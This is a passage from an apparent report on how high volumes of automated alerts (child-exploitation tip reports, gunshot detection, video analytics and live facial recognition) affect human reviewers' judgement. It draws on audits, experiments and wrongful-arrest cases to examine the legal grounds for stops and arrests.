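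*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) examined the system for reporting online child exploitation from the perspectives of platforms, NCMEC and the police. In Stanford Law School's discussion of the study, *Stanford Internet Observatory’s CyberTipline Report*, Shelby Grossman said that everyone in the field already knew officers were overwhelmed. She said the core problem was that officers feel unable to tell which reports to investigate first. *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, the Stanford Internet Observatory's summary of the study, attributes the difficulties to low-quality reports from many platforms, NCMEC's slow progress with technology to help police sort reports, and legal constraints.

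The queue model supports Grossman's emphasis on priorities. If the two reviewers in the invented control room could reliably pick out the most urgent tenth of their alerts and check those first, those alerts would wait 28 seconds on average instead of 4.6 minutes, even without a third reviewer. The others would wait about five minutes. But this works only if something in the alert shows that it is urgent, and SNCF's sparse screen showed little that could indicate urgency.

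NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025, more than 99% of them from companies. About 1.9 million concerned a specific US state, or about 5,200 a day. NCMEC marked more than 53,000 of the 21.3 million reports, about one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

Many reports were of little use to the police. More than 10% of those from companies lacked the information NCMEC needed to work out where the offence had happened. NCMEC names twelve companies, including Zoom, Grindr and xAI, for which more than half of the reports lacked this information. Amazon's AI services sent over 1.1 million reports about suspected abuse material in AI training data, without any usable information about an offender or victim. NCMEC saw significant improvements from Amazon's AI services, Grindr and xAI in early 2026, so part of the problem was how companies filled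 in their reports.

Companies also left out information that would help police set priorities. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI*, its staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025. The companies had labelled just over 11,000, although the reporting form had included an option to do so since October 2023.

Germany's federal police, the BKA, received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, about 560 a day, according to BMI, BKA and UBSKM (2025), a joint press release by the interior ministry, the BKA and the federal commissioner for child sexual abuse. BKA staff found 106,353 of them (52%) relevant under German criminal law. According to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, the BKA passed cases on to state authorities about 16,000 times, and its officials were already overwhelmed. One case may combine several reports, so more than 16,000 reports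 (8%) may have been useful.

The volume has hardly changed since. Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, found that the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day in June, about half of them not criminally relevant. The BKA had warned that reports would fall drastically after the EU exemption allowing platforms' voluntary scanning of private messages expired in April 2026, but some large platforms continued scanning on other legal grounds.

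A member of the German parliament quoted by Meister went a little too far in calling almost half of the reports false, because a platform can correctly describe an image that is legal in Germany. Such a report is closer to an alert about a maintenance worker on the tracks. The BKA's check still mattered to the people concerned, because it stopped about 99,000 reports in one year from being treated as evidence of a crime.

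A BKA deletion request also illustrates acceptance by default. In 2025 the BKA urgently asked the hosting company Flokinet to delete two videos as criminal content. One was a documentary about the composer Hans Zimmer and the other a song by a Spanish opera singer, as Meister (2026) reports in *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist*. The server had been offline for half a year. Flokinet pointed out the mistake within two hours, but the BKA withdrew the request only days later, after questions from the press. It explained that in investigations with large amounts of data, it automatically collects links from criminal platforms and asks providers to delete the content. These links did not come from NCMEC, and nobody was arrested, but apparently no one at the BKA had opened them before it made a serious accusation.

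As with video alerts, someone else's software largely determines how many of these reports arrive. A police force cannot raise a platform's threshold, just as SNCF's reviewers could not switch off a bad camera. But a report about an image can still lead to an offender after a week in the queue, while an alert about someone on the tracks may be worthless after five minutes. The child abuse figures are therefore good evidence about backlogs and unusable reports, but they provide little evidence about decisions that reviewers have to make in seconds.

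### Gunshot alerts in Chicago and New York

Gunshot detection is closer to video in this respect. Microphones around a city pick up a loud bang, software estimates where it came from, and police go there at once. The best-known product is ShotSpotter, made by SoundThinking.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers 50,176 confirmed alerts between January 2020 and May 2021, each of which led to a police response, or about 97 responses a day. Police had recorded an outcome for 41,830 of the alerts and found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556, which is 9.1% of all alerts and 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome. The Hill's *ShotSpotter technology does little stop gun crime* reports that only 1,056 alerts, about 2%, appeared to have led directly to an investigatory stop.

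SoundThinking objects in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that the data were incomplete, as the audit acknowledged, and that the audit examined how the police used the product, not how well it worked. The objection is fair, because a gunman may leave before officers arrive, so a lack of evidence doesn't prove that nobody fired. The audit shows how rarely a response produced something the police could use, but it doesn't give the technology's false positive rate.

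New York's results were similar. The New York City Comptroller's *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations* (2024) found that only 13% of alerts were confirmed shootings. Joseph and Carrion (2024) report that officers spent nearly 430 hours in June 2023 on alerts they never confirmed. The contract gave the company little reason to reduce the number of unconfirmed alerts. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, the contract's performance target focused on missed shootings and did not measure whether alerts were correct. A supplier can meet such a target by sending more alerts, which the police then have to check.

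Gunshot alerts and video alerts both concern rare events, arrive without warning and lose value quickly. But someone who listens to a recording can judge only whether it sounds like a shot, so the decisive check takes place in the street and affects whoever is there. A video reviewer can look at the scene, so a good control room should be able to stop many more false alerts before anyone leaves the station. A summary of the Chicago Office of Inspector General's audit, *Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology*, reports evidence that the system had changed how some officers perceived and treated people in areas with frequent alerts. A high volume of alerts can therefore harm people even if no single alert points to them.

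### Control rooms with few alerts

Many systems produce too few alerts to overwhelm reviewers. SNCF's produced about 28 a day. At a minute each, that is roughly half an hour of work, which its existing staff handled. The Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition produced fewer than six alerts a day on average across London, and Western Australia's produced about three per deployment. At those volumes, officers can spend several minutes on each face.

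Low alert volume, though, depends partly on the threshold the operator chooses. In the invented control room, a single reviewer would be busy only 19% of the time at the "high" threshold, while the "low" threshold would require at least ten reviewers on duty at all hours. An operator that can't afford more reviewers may therefore raise the threshold to shorten its queue. That can be reasonable, but it replaces a countable backlog of unopened alerts with missed incidents, and the operator usually can't tell how many it has missed.

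Even with a low daily average, a control room can within a quarter of an hour receive more alerts than it can review. SNCF's average would be the same if all 28 alerts arrived together during a storm.

### How to tell whether a control room is overloaded

To decide whether a control room can cope, an operator needs to know when each alert arrived, when a reviewer opened and closed it, and what the reviewer decided, because the number of alerts per day is not enough on its own. The operator can calculate most of the useful measurements from those four entries.

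| Measurement | Sign of overload |
|---|---|
| Alerts in each five- or fifteen-minute period | More than the reviewers on duty can check at their normal pace |
| Time from alert to opening, including the slowest 5% | Longer than the incident is likely to last |
| Time per check, for each type of alert | Much shorter when many alerts are waiting |
| Share of alerts never opened | Rises during bursts |
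| Share of alerts passed on, for each type | Changes sharply when the queue is long |
| Time needed to clear the queue after a burst | Lasts into the next busy period |

The slowest 5% matter because the mean wait can be 18 seconds even when a few alerts wait several minutes. The operator also has to record how much of each shift reviewers spend on other work, because two people who each spend half their time on alerts have the capacity of one.

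The best way to detect acceptance or dismissal by default is to compare reviewers' decisions in busy and quiet periods. Some differences are justified, because a rainstorm produces more false alerts and reviewers should then dismiss a larger share of alerts. The comparison is more convincing within one type of alert, and better still if someone later reviews a sample from both periods without time pressure. If that person overturns many more of the decisions made in busy periods, the queue is affecting the reviewers' judgement.

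How busy reviewers can be before they are overloaded depends on how long alerts can safely wait. If two reviewers take one minute per check and are busy 80% of the time, the average wait is under two minutes. That may be acceptable for an abandoned bag but far too long for a person in a railway tunnel. The operator has to decide how long each type of alert can safely wait, then work out how many reviewers that requires during the worst hour it expects. It should do the same for patrols, because alerts that are reviewed quickly may still queue at the command post.

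## How reviewers judge alerts and where their judgement fails

Reviewers can misjudge alerts even when a short queue gives them time to look at each one. Some causes of error push reviewers towards accepting alerts and others towards dismissing them, so a high volume of alerts can lead one control room to approve almost all of them and another to ignore almost all of them.

### Four causes of error

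Automation bias, or relying too much on the software, pushes reviewers towards acceptance, even if the picture suggests that the software is wrong.

Reviewers who distrust alerts tend to dismiss them. A reviewer who has seen the same bench reported as an abandoned bag fifty times will expect a bench the next time too, and may hardly look. Hospital staff can similarly respond slowly to real alarms after hearing many invalid ones. The expectation is often reasonable. In the invented control room, 18 of the 2,610 daily alerts are true, so a reviewer who dismissed every alert unseen would be right 99.3% of the time.

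Attention also declines during a long session, and the effect depends on the task. Someone watching for an intruder is likely to overlook one, while someone comparing faces may accept a false match. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) cites earlier experiments in which people became considerably worse, over a single long session, at noticing that two photos showed different people. Time pressure had a similar effect, so a tired or hurried reviewer is more likely to confirm a wrong match. *See no evil*, a review of research on CCTV operators, lists long shifts, distraction and too much information among their difficulties.

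The fourth cause is rarity. People miss rare things more often than common ones, even when they are looking for them, because they get used to the common answer and settle on it too soon. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) cites laboratory work on photo ID checks in which people detected mismatches less well when only 10% of cases were mismatches.

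The resulting mistake depends on how accurate the software is. In the invented control room, true alerts are rare, so reviewers will tend to dismiss them. In the Metropolitan Police's recent figures for live facial recognition, only 10 of 2,077 alerts were false, so reviewers will tend to accept the rare wrong match. More accurate software may therefore make each remaining false match harder for reviewers to catch, although it wrongly matches far fewer people.

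| Cause | Likely mistake | When it is strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Accepting false alerts | The reviewer believes the software is usually right |
| Distrust | Dismissing true alerts | The reviewer has seen many false alerts |
| Declining attention | Overlooking events, or accepting wrong face matches | Late in a long session |
| Rarity | Choosing whichever answer is more common | Nearly all alerts are true, or nearly all are false |

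A reviewer who distrusts the alerts can dismiss a real fight because they don't look properly. When real fights are rare, a reviewer may also dismiss one because they don't see it, even after looking carefully.

A high volume of alerts can make all four worse. Reviewers have less time for each check, so it becomes tempting to accept the software's verdict. The volume also tires them and, if most of the alerts are false, gives them more reasons to distrust the alerts. Whether they end up accepting or dismissing alerts without proper checks probably depends partly on how often the software has been right so far.

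### Passport staff who did no better than students

White and colleagues ran the 2015 experiment that most closely resembles the work of people who check face matches. They tested 24 Australian passport staff who routinely reviewed results from face recognition software, seven specialist facial examiners and 48 untrained people. In each trial, participants saw an applicant's passport photo and eight similar faces that commercial software had picked from more than a million passport holders. They had 18 seconds to decide whether the applicant was among the eight and, if so, which one. The eight included an older photo of the applicant in half of the 180 trials.

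The passport staff were right 48.1% of the time, the untrained people 47.6% and the specialist examiners 69.1%. Somebody who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%. The passport staff had worked at the passport office for eight years on average, but those with more experience did no better.

The examiners did better mainly because they picked the wrong person less often. When the applicant was in the list, they were as likely as everyone else to say that nobody matched. This is the kind of expertise that helps somebody whom software has wrongly matched. But there were only seven examiners, and the experiment can't show whether they owed their skill to training, feedback from colleagues or natural ability. Individual scores among all the passport officers ranged from 20% to 85%, a much bigger spread than the gap between the two groups.

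Lack of time doesn't seem to explain the low scores. In a first experiment, which had no time limit, 36 students took about ten seconds per list and were right about 42% of the time. Giving control-room reviewers twice as long per face match might therefore help little if they have already decided after ten seconds.

The faces were hard to tell apart because the software had chosen them for their similarity. White and colleagues suggest that searching an enormous database makes the human task harder, since the database is likely to contain somebody who looks very much like the person in the photo. This applies directly to retrospective searches, where police also receive a list of candidates. Reviewing a live alert is simpler because it usually involves comparing only two faces, but a false live alert also occurs only when the software has rated two different people's faces as similar.

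People make many mistakes matching faces even without software. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photos with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photos. They were no more accurate than students on a second task, and no better than the general population on a standard face-matching test.

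### How much a wrong label adds

Fysh and Bindemann tried to measure what the machine's verdict adds to these errors. They showed 30 students 210 pairs of faces, each labelled "same", "different" or "unresolved". The labels were correct for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the rest. Only 15 pairs showed different people, because impostors are rare at a real border. The students knew that some labels were wrong and were told to ignore every label.

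| Label | Right answers when both photos showed the same person | Right answers when they showed different people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 81% | 69% |
| Unresolved | 76% | 63% |
| Wrong | 72% | 61% |

The students did significantly worse with wrong labels than with correct ones, so they had not managed to ignore the labels. Wrong labels also reduced accuracy in two further experiments.

A false face alert corresponds to the bottom right of the table, where two different people are labelled "same". The students accepted 39% of those pairs, but they also accepted 37% of the mismatched pairs with no label. The wrong label seems to have added only a little to an already large error rate. Each student saw just three mismatched pairs labelled "same", so both the 39% and the two-point difference are rough. If the pattern holds for police reviewers, warning them about automation bias will not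 solve the main problem, which is that strangers' faces are hard to compare.

### Advice that fits the reviewer's own view

Police officers do not automatically follow software recommendations. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested 124 Dutch officers with a mock system based on one the Dutch police were developing. Each officer read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) and chose between two places to wait for the fleeing suspects. The system recommended one of the two places. Interviews with police had shown which choice officers would normally consider right. For example, they expect cash machine robbers to escape by motorway in a fast car.

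The officers completed 294 scenarios. When the advice fitted their professional judgement, they rated their trust in it at about 5.3 on a scale of 1 to 7. When it didn't, they rated their trust at 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one. The explanations made no statistically significant difference. Officers who trusted the advice more were more likely to follow it.

Selten and colleagues conclude that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs, is a greater risk here than automation bias. That seems right for this experiment, but the difference was only about half a point, and even advice that contradicted the officers' judgement scored above the middle of the scale. The officers also lacked long experience of the system being right, which is how automation bias usually develops.

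A reviewer is therefore most likely to catch the alert errors that look odd. If software reports a fight between two elderly women at a bus stop, the reviewer will probably check. If it reports one between young men outside a bar at midnight, the reviewer may accept it because it is what they expect. Selten and colleagues also warn that officers will not correct errors that agree with their own prejudices. Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) argue in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* that whether an explanation helps an officer to follow, reject or cross-check advice depends on the officer, the task and the organisation.

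A much larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people correct discriminatory advice (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some decided alone. Others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants who had AI advice which kind of AI it came from, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

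The warning did not measurably change how much participants relied on the advice. They were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and their choices shifted against women and Italians. But they did not follow either system closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by following the advice.

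Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software, rather than automation bias. The label fits, since the professionals ignored most of the system's advice, but they still absorbed its bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the work for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

The follow-up interviews may be just as relevant to control rooms. Participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A reviewer whose supervisor wants patrols sent quickly is in a similar position.

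### Camera operators with automated help

There is less evidence on video alerts than on faces. In *Semi-automated CCTV surveillance*, Dadashi, Stedmon and Pridmore (2013) built a simulated system that helped people detect and track targets on camera and gave them varying amounts of information about its confidence. They measured how much participants relied on the system, how heavy their workload felt, and how well they did on a simultaneous second task, an indicator of spare attention. When the confidence information was reliable, participants' workload fell and they had more attention to spare.

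That supports putting a confidence score on the screen, as the Norwegian system PACA does and SNCF's system did not. But the score has to be reliable, because one that shows 90% for both benches and intruders would only encourage automation bias. Reviewers with spare capacity may also still be inaccurate, since a reviewer who has stopped checking the software's work will find the job easier too.

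*Hybrid Security Systems* compares trained and untrained people on a surveillance task, with and without AI. With AI, untrained people worked faster and found more targets, but they also made more mistakes, even as their trust and confidence rose. Trained people also worked faster and missed less with AI, without making more mistakes. A control room that looked only at its detection rate after introducing AI could therefore miss a rise in the false alerts its reviewers pass on.

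Experienced operators may avoid some errors by waiting before they judge. In an eye-tracking study described in the University of Bristol's *'Waiting strategy' helps street camera operators to judge suspicious events*, CCTV operators seemed to spot potential trouble very quickly but then delayed their judgement for about two seconds, which gave them more information. A reviewer who is dismissing the hundredth repeat of the same false alert may well skip that delay, and could then dismiss the next alert even if it shows a person.

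Recent studies have examined what checking an AI feels like more than how the number of checks affects the result. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as working out where the AI was weak or concentrating on borderline cases. Control-room reviewers would probably prefer this too, but they might then skip a genuine alert. The study used design workshops with a single time limit, so it can't show how many errors the time pressure caused.

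### What London officers did with 42 matches

Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, observed six trials of live facial recognition between June 2018 and February 2019. They sat with the officers who checked real alerts and watched what happened in the street. Their figures are out of date as a measure of the software, since the force's later systems produce a far smaller share of false alerts, but they are still useful for studying what the officers did.

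The software sent an alert if the similarity score reached 0.55. An officer then looked at the two images and decided, on the balance of probabilities, whether the match was credible. If it was, the officer radioed a description to a team nearby.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Matches the researchers could analyse | 42 |
| Judged not credible | 16 |
| Judged credible | 26 |
| Lost in the crowd | 4 |
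| Stopped for an identity check | 22 |
| Stopped and wrongly matched | 14 |
| Stopped and correctly matched | 8 |

So almost two-thirds of the people officers stopped were not the person on the watchlist. Human review still improved the result, since 36% of the stops were correct, compared with at least 19% if officers had acted on every match.

These numbers suggest that officers accepted at least 47% of the false matches. The exact share is unknown because nobody confirmed the identity of the 16 people whose matches officers rejected, or of the four who disappeared. The 47% figure assumes that all 16 rejections were right and that all four missing people were on the watchlist, so that officers accepted 14 of 30 false matches. Any other assumption gives a higher share.

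Overload can't be the reason, because the second trial produced one alert in ten hours and officers wrongly accepted it. At the first trial, they had accepted all four alerts they were able to act on, some immediately, and all four were wrong. Officers first rejected an alert partway through the third trial. By then they had accepted seven, six of which proved wrong.

Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene". Automation bias would produce one, but so would a practical calculation. An officer in the van who is unsure can leave the team in the street to find out with an identity check. The check takes the police a few minutes, and most of the burden falls on the person they stop.

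Haste made officers' judgement worse in one case. The radios and tablets had failed, so an officer decided very quickly and left the van to follow someone on foot, but the match was wrong. In another case, officers could not enlarge the picture on the system. One officer went after the man while colleagues in the van were still discussing the match. They had begun to think he was probably not the wanted man because of an apparent age difference, but by then he had been stopped and the match turned out to be correct, so a more thorough check does not always give a better answer.

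The officers also became more sceptical. They rejected none of the five matches at the first two trials, but 16 of the 37 at the other four. In two of the rejected matches, the person was the wrong gender, which a reviewer can usually see at a glance. In some cases, officers in the street who had received the match on a handheld device stopped the person even though someone in the control room had already rejected it.

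Reviewers may still let through many of the remaining false matches, since officers spoke to six of the ten people falsely matched in 2024–25. The force did not say whether a reviewer had rejected the other four matches, but these few cases give no reason to think reviewers now catch nearly all of the software's mistakes.

### From the laboratory to the control room

The findings on faces largely hold for trained staff too. Passport officers did as badly as students, and London police officers accepted at least 47% of false matches during live operations. Passport officers with more years of experience did no better, so a force can't assume that its longest-serving reviewers are its best. The specialist examiners did much better, but a control room is unlikely to have many of them on a night shift.

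Other results are less certain to apply. Real reviewers could be more accurate than the students in experiments, who risk nothing by making a mistake and usually work alone with two pictures. A reviewer may face an inquiry after a mistake, and may be able to look at other cameras or ask a colleague. But experiments may miss some of the effects of tiredness and rare targets, because they seldom last longer than an hour and often include far more real targets than a control room would see, to avoid needing thousands of trials. In the 2015 passport experiment, the applicant appeared in half of the lists, whereas by one estimate only one passport application in 400 is fraudulent.

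Face experiments also provide little evidence about alerts that are easy to check. A reviewer can see at a glance, for example, that a reported intruder is a branch. The RATP's reviewers dismissed more than 99% of their Olympic alerts, and there is no sign that they found most of those decisions difficult. Nobody appears to have checked afterwards whether any of the dismissals were wrong.

No published study appears to have varied the number of alerts reviewers receive in live policing and measured how their decisions changed, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Experiments support each part of the argument that high alert volumes harm judgement, but nobody has shown how large the combined effect is in a police control room or how many alerts it takes to cause it.

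Logs from South Wales Police's trial of live facial recognition allow a rough comparison of how operators judged alerts at high and low volumes. Around the Champions League final in Cardiff in 2017, the system sent 2,632 alerts in four days, and operators judged 78 (3%) credible. At the force's other deployments up to March 2018, it sent 268 alerts in total, and operators judged 80 (30%) credible. Operators may have dismissed alerts reflexively around the final because there were so many. It is at least as likely that their judgements were right, because the force had used many poor watchlist photos for the final and later improved both its photos and its software. Someone would have had to check a sample of the rejected matches to determine which explanation was correct.

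### Why most forwarded alerts can still be wrong

Even a good reviewer can't fully make up for software whose alerts are nearly always false. The invented control room gets 18 true and 2,592 false alerts a day. Suppose its reviewers forward 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones. They then forward about 16 true alerts and 130 false ones, so 11% of the alerts they forward are true.

Suppose haste makes reviewers pass on 20% of the false alerts instead of 5%. They still forward 16 true alerts, but now also 518 false ones, so only 3% of the alerts they forward are true. Review removes 95% of the false alerts in the first case and 80% in the second, but most of the forwarded alerts are still false because there were so many false ones to begin with.

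The calculation is simplest with odds, the number of true alerts for each false one:

**odds after review = odds before review × (share of true alerts passed on ÷ share of false alerts passed on)**

Before review, there is one true alert for every 144 false ones. The careful reviewers forward 90% of true alerts and 5% of false ones. This makes them 18 times as likely to forward a true alert as a false one, so they forward one true alert for every eight false ones, and one forwarded alert in nine is right. The hasty reviewers also forward 90% of true alerts, but they forward 20% of false ones. They are 4.5 times as likely to forward a true alert as a false one, so they forward one true alert for every 32 false ones. For half of the forwarded alerts to be right, reviewers who still forward 90% of true alerts could forward no more than one false alert in 160.

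The table adds two other kinds of reviewer, also invented.

| Reviewer | True alerts passed on | False alerts passed on | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (passes 90% of true, 5% of false) | 16 | 130 | 11% |
| Hasty (90% of true, 20% of false) | 16 | 518 | 3% |
| Distrustful (50% of true, 1% of false) | 9 | 26 | 26% |
| Not looking (20% of both) | 4 | 518 | 0.7% |

The distrustful reviewers forward the highest share of correct alerts and send the fewest patrols to innocent people, but they dismiss half of the real incidents the software found. A force that judged its reviewers only by how often their forwarded alerts were right would reward them for dismissing so many. The reviewers who do not look at the alerts forward a random selection, so the share of correct alerts is the same after review as before, however many they dismiss.

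The 5% and 20% are assumptions, and no study shows how quickly the rate rises from one to the other as the queue grows. The 5% may be too high for branches and benches. It looks far too low for face matches, because the students accepted more than a third of mismatched pairs and the London officers accepted at least 47% of false matches.

The share of reviewed alerts that are true matters more than either figure. With the Metropolitan Police's 2,067 true and 10 false alerts, even the hasty reviewers would forward about 1,860 true alerts and two false ones, so 99.9% of the alerts they forwarded would be true. In the invented control room, the same reviewers would send a patrol to a false alert more than 500 times a day, or about once every three minutes.

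## How a false alert becomes a stop, an arrest or a detention

Control room staff who rush can send patrols to hundreds of false alerts a day, but officers may arrest someone only if they have reasons to suspect that particular person. The more they restrict someone's freedom, the stronger those reasons must be. An alert often justifies a closer look but rarely justifies detention. Most known wrongful arrests started with police believing a single face match and failing to check whether the person could have committed the crime, rather than with an overloaded control room.

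### What police need before a stop or an arrest

Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every EU member state and the United Kingdom, allows an arrest on "reasonable suspicion" of an offence. In *Fox, Campbell and Hartley v United Kingdom* (1990), the European Court of Human Rights held that reasonable suspicion requires facts or information that would satisfy an objective observer that the person may have committed the offence, so an officer's sincere belief is not enough. Police in Northern Ireland had arrested the three applicants as suspected terrorists. Two of them had been convicted of terrorist offences seven years earlier, but the Court did not consider those convictions enough to justify the suspicion.

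The police need much less evidence to arrest someone than to charge them, because an arrest is partly a way to find out more. In *O'Hara* (1997), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, accepted that an officer's suspicion could come from a briefing, but said that a superior's order to arrest someone could not by itself provide reasonable grounds. By the same logic, a patrol that hears only "the system has flagged him" lacks reasonable grounds to arrest him, because it has been told to act without being told why he is suspected.

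The grounds for measures short of arrest vary between countries. French police may check the identity of anyone they have a plausible reason to suspect of an offence. They may also check people they do not suspect, either in places and at times a prosecutor has set in writing or to prevent a specific threat to public order. They can hold someone who cannot or will not prove their identity for up to four hours. Police in England and Wales have no general power to demand identification, so people can usually walk away from an officer's questions. To search someone, officers normally need reasonable grounds to suspect they will find a weapon or stolen goods. For an arrest, they need reasonable grounds to suspect an offence and a reason why the arrest is necessary.

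In France, if a prosecutor has authorised identity checks in a station, officers need no grounds for choosing one passenger over another. They can therefore check someone because of a false alert, and that person has little chance of challenging the check for lack of suspicion.

In the United States, by contrast, reasonable suspicion justifies only a brief stop, and an arrest requires "probable cause", a higher standard. The American cases below are therefore failures under a stricter rule for arrests than the European one.

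### Whether an alert is enough

The European Court of Human Rights has not set a minimum probability for reasonable suspicion, but an objective observer would want to know how often alerts of the same kind are right.

| Alert | Share correct | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Invented control room, before review | 0.7% | Whether anything happened |
| Invented control room, after careful review | 11% | Whether anything happened |
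| London face matches that led to a stop, 2018–19 | 36% | Who the person is |
| London face matches, 2024–25, before review | 99.5% | Why the person is on the watchlist |

In the first row, 144 of 145 alerts are false, so nobody could reasonably suspect a person because of an alert alone. But a reviewer who sees someone walking through a closed tunnel has observed the offence directly, so the software's error rate hardly matters. For most behaviour-detection alerts, the grounds for a stop have to come from what the reviewer sees in the image.

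A recent live face match in London is strong evidence of identity, but not of an offence. Evidence of an offence has to come from whatever put the person on the watchlist. If that was a court warrant, officers can rely on it. If the police only want to check that the person is obeying a court order, even a perfect match gives them no grounds for an arrest.

Searching a large database for an unknown suspect is riskier. Suppose a database holds photos of 100 million people and the software wrongly matches one in a million of them to the suspect's picture. The search returns about 100 false matches. If the culprit is also in the database and the software finds them, one of about 101 matches is right.

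Comparing the faces again helps only a little. Fysh and Bindemann's students accepted 81% of correctly labelled genuine pairs and 39% of false matches. Reviewers who did as well would still accept about 48 wrong people for each right one. If the culprit must live near the scene and only one lookalike in 1,000 does, a matched person who lives nearby would be the culprit about 91% of the time, even if nobody compared the faces again. Reasonable suspicion in such cases depends far more on facts like this than on how similar the photos look.

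The main argument for letting an alert justify a closer look but not a detention is that checking another camera, or sending an officer to watch, does the person little harm and may supply the missing facts, whereas an arrest does them great harm and may supply none. The AI Act takes the same approach in banning adverse legal decisions based solely on a biometric match.

A gun alert is the hardest case for this argument, because people could die while officers wait for more facts. If a reviewer can't rule out a gun, officers may have to approach at once, and a court would take the urgency into account. In *Fox*, however, the Court said that even the need to fight terrorism could not justify stretching the idea of reasonableness until the protection lost its substance. Urgency may justify approaching someone, but not keeping them in handcuffs after officers have found no gun.

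### Angela Lipps spent 163 days in jail

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, was in jail from 14 July to 24 December 2025 over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, more than 1,000 miles from her home. Police in neighbouring West Fargo had run the photo on a fake ID through Clearview AI, which searches billions of pictures taken from the internet. Sottile reports in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* that the software found "a potential suspect with similar features" to Lipps.

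The first human check seems to have worked. West Fargo's detectives decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone with the fraud in their own city. But West Fargo police told MPR News that they had shared the result with Fargo police at Fargo's request (*Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, 2026). Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, said his detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also sent in the surveillance photos of the woman at the bank.

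The software had compared the wrong picture, the photo on the fake ID, so a more accurate algorithm could not have solved the problem. As Zibolski pointed out, someone who uses a fake ID isn't necessarily the person pictured on it. Even if the photo had been of Lipps, it would not have shown that she was ever in the bank.

The second check was a Fargo detective's own comparison. According to PPC Land, the detective reportedly wrote in court documents that Lipps appeared to match the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle. Lipps's complaint, as summarised in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), alleges that she differs from the woman on the video in build, facial features and tattoos. Zibolski told CNN that investigators had also taken steps "independent of AI", but it is unclear what evidence these produced. Lipps's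 lawyers say they have seen no attempt to find out whether she had been in North Dakota.

On 1 July, a judge signed a warrant for her arrest anywhere in the country. PPC Land reports that nobody from the Fargo police contacted her before the arrest. The judge could have stopped the case, but judges usually approve warrants based on what the detective has written, so their approval is a weak safeguard if that account already contains the mistake.

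The face match may not explain all 163 days. Lipps spent more than three months in a Tennessee jail, and her complaint links that period partly to alleged probation violations in an unrelated case. Fargo police said they could not tell whether those violations or a fight against extradition had caused the delay. Her lawyers, however, have seen an email of 14 July in which North Dakota officers were told of her arrest. A North Dakota court set a bond of $100,000, which she could not pay. Her defence lawyer then produced bank records indicating that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. Prosecutors told the detective about the records on 12 December, and the charges were dropped eleven days later.

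Prairie Public (2026) reported that on 17 March 2026 Zibolski said news coverage had lacked key context. A week later he admitted errors and apologised to the community, but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. According to KFGO (2026), a local radio station, he told reporters that he had found no malicious conduct, only perhaps "a lack of knowledge" or an oversight.

He also issued a temporary directive, and Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) lists its five requirements. Only the criminal investigation division may use the technology, a commander must approve each case and track every submission, and searches must go through state or federal bodies, not another department's system. The directive would have blocked the West Fargo match. But none of the five requirements obliges detectives to find other evidence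 before they ask for a warrant, so a wrong match from an approved database could still lead to an arrest.

Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million on 15 September 2026. According to Ratanpal (2026), in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, her five claims include violation of her civil rights and malicious prosecution, and the city declined to comment. Lipps does not accuse the detective of running the software himself, so her lawsuit is mainly about what police did with the result of someone else's search.

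### When police trust a match over an alibi

Police in Florida accused a man named Dillon of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, the key evidence against his alibi was a match between his photo and an image of the suspect. He was later cleared. In June 2026 he joined a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) against the Jacksonville Beach police and others. The lawsuit alleges that they let an error-prone system "stand in for an investigation".

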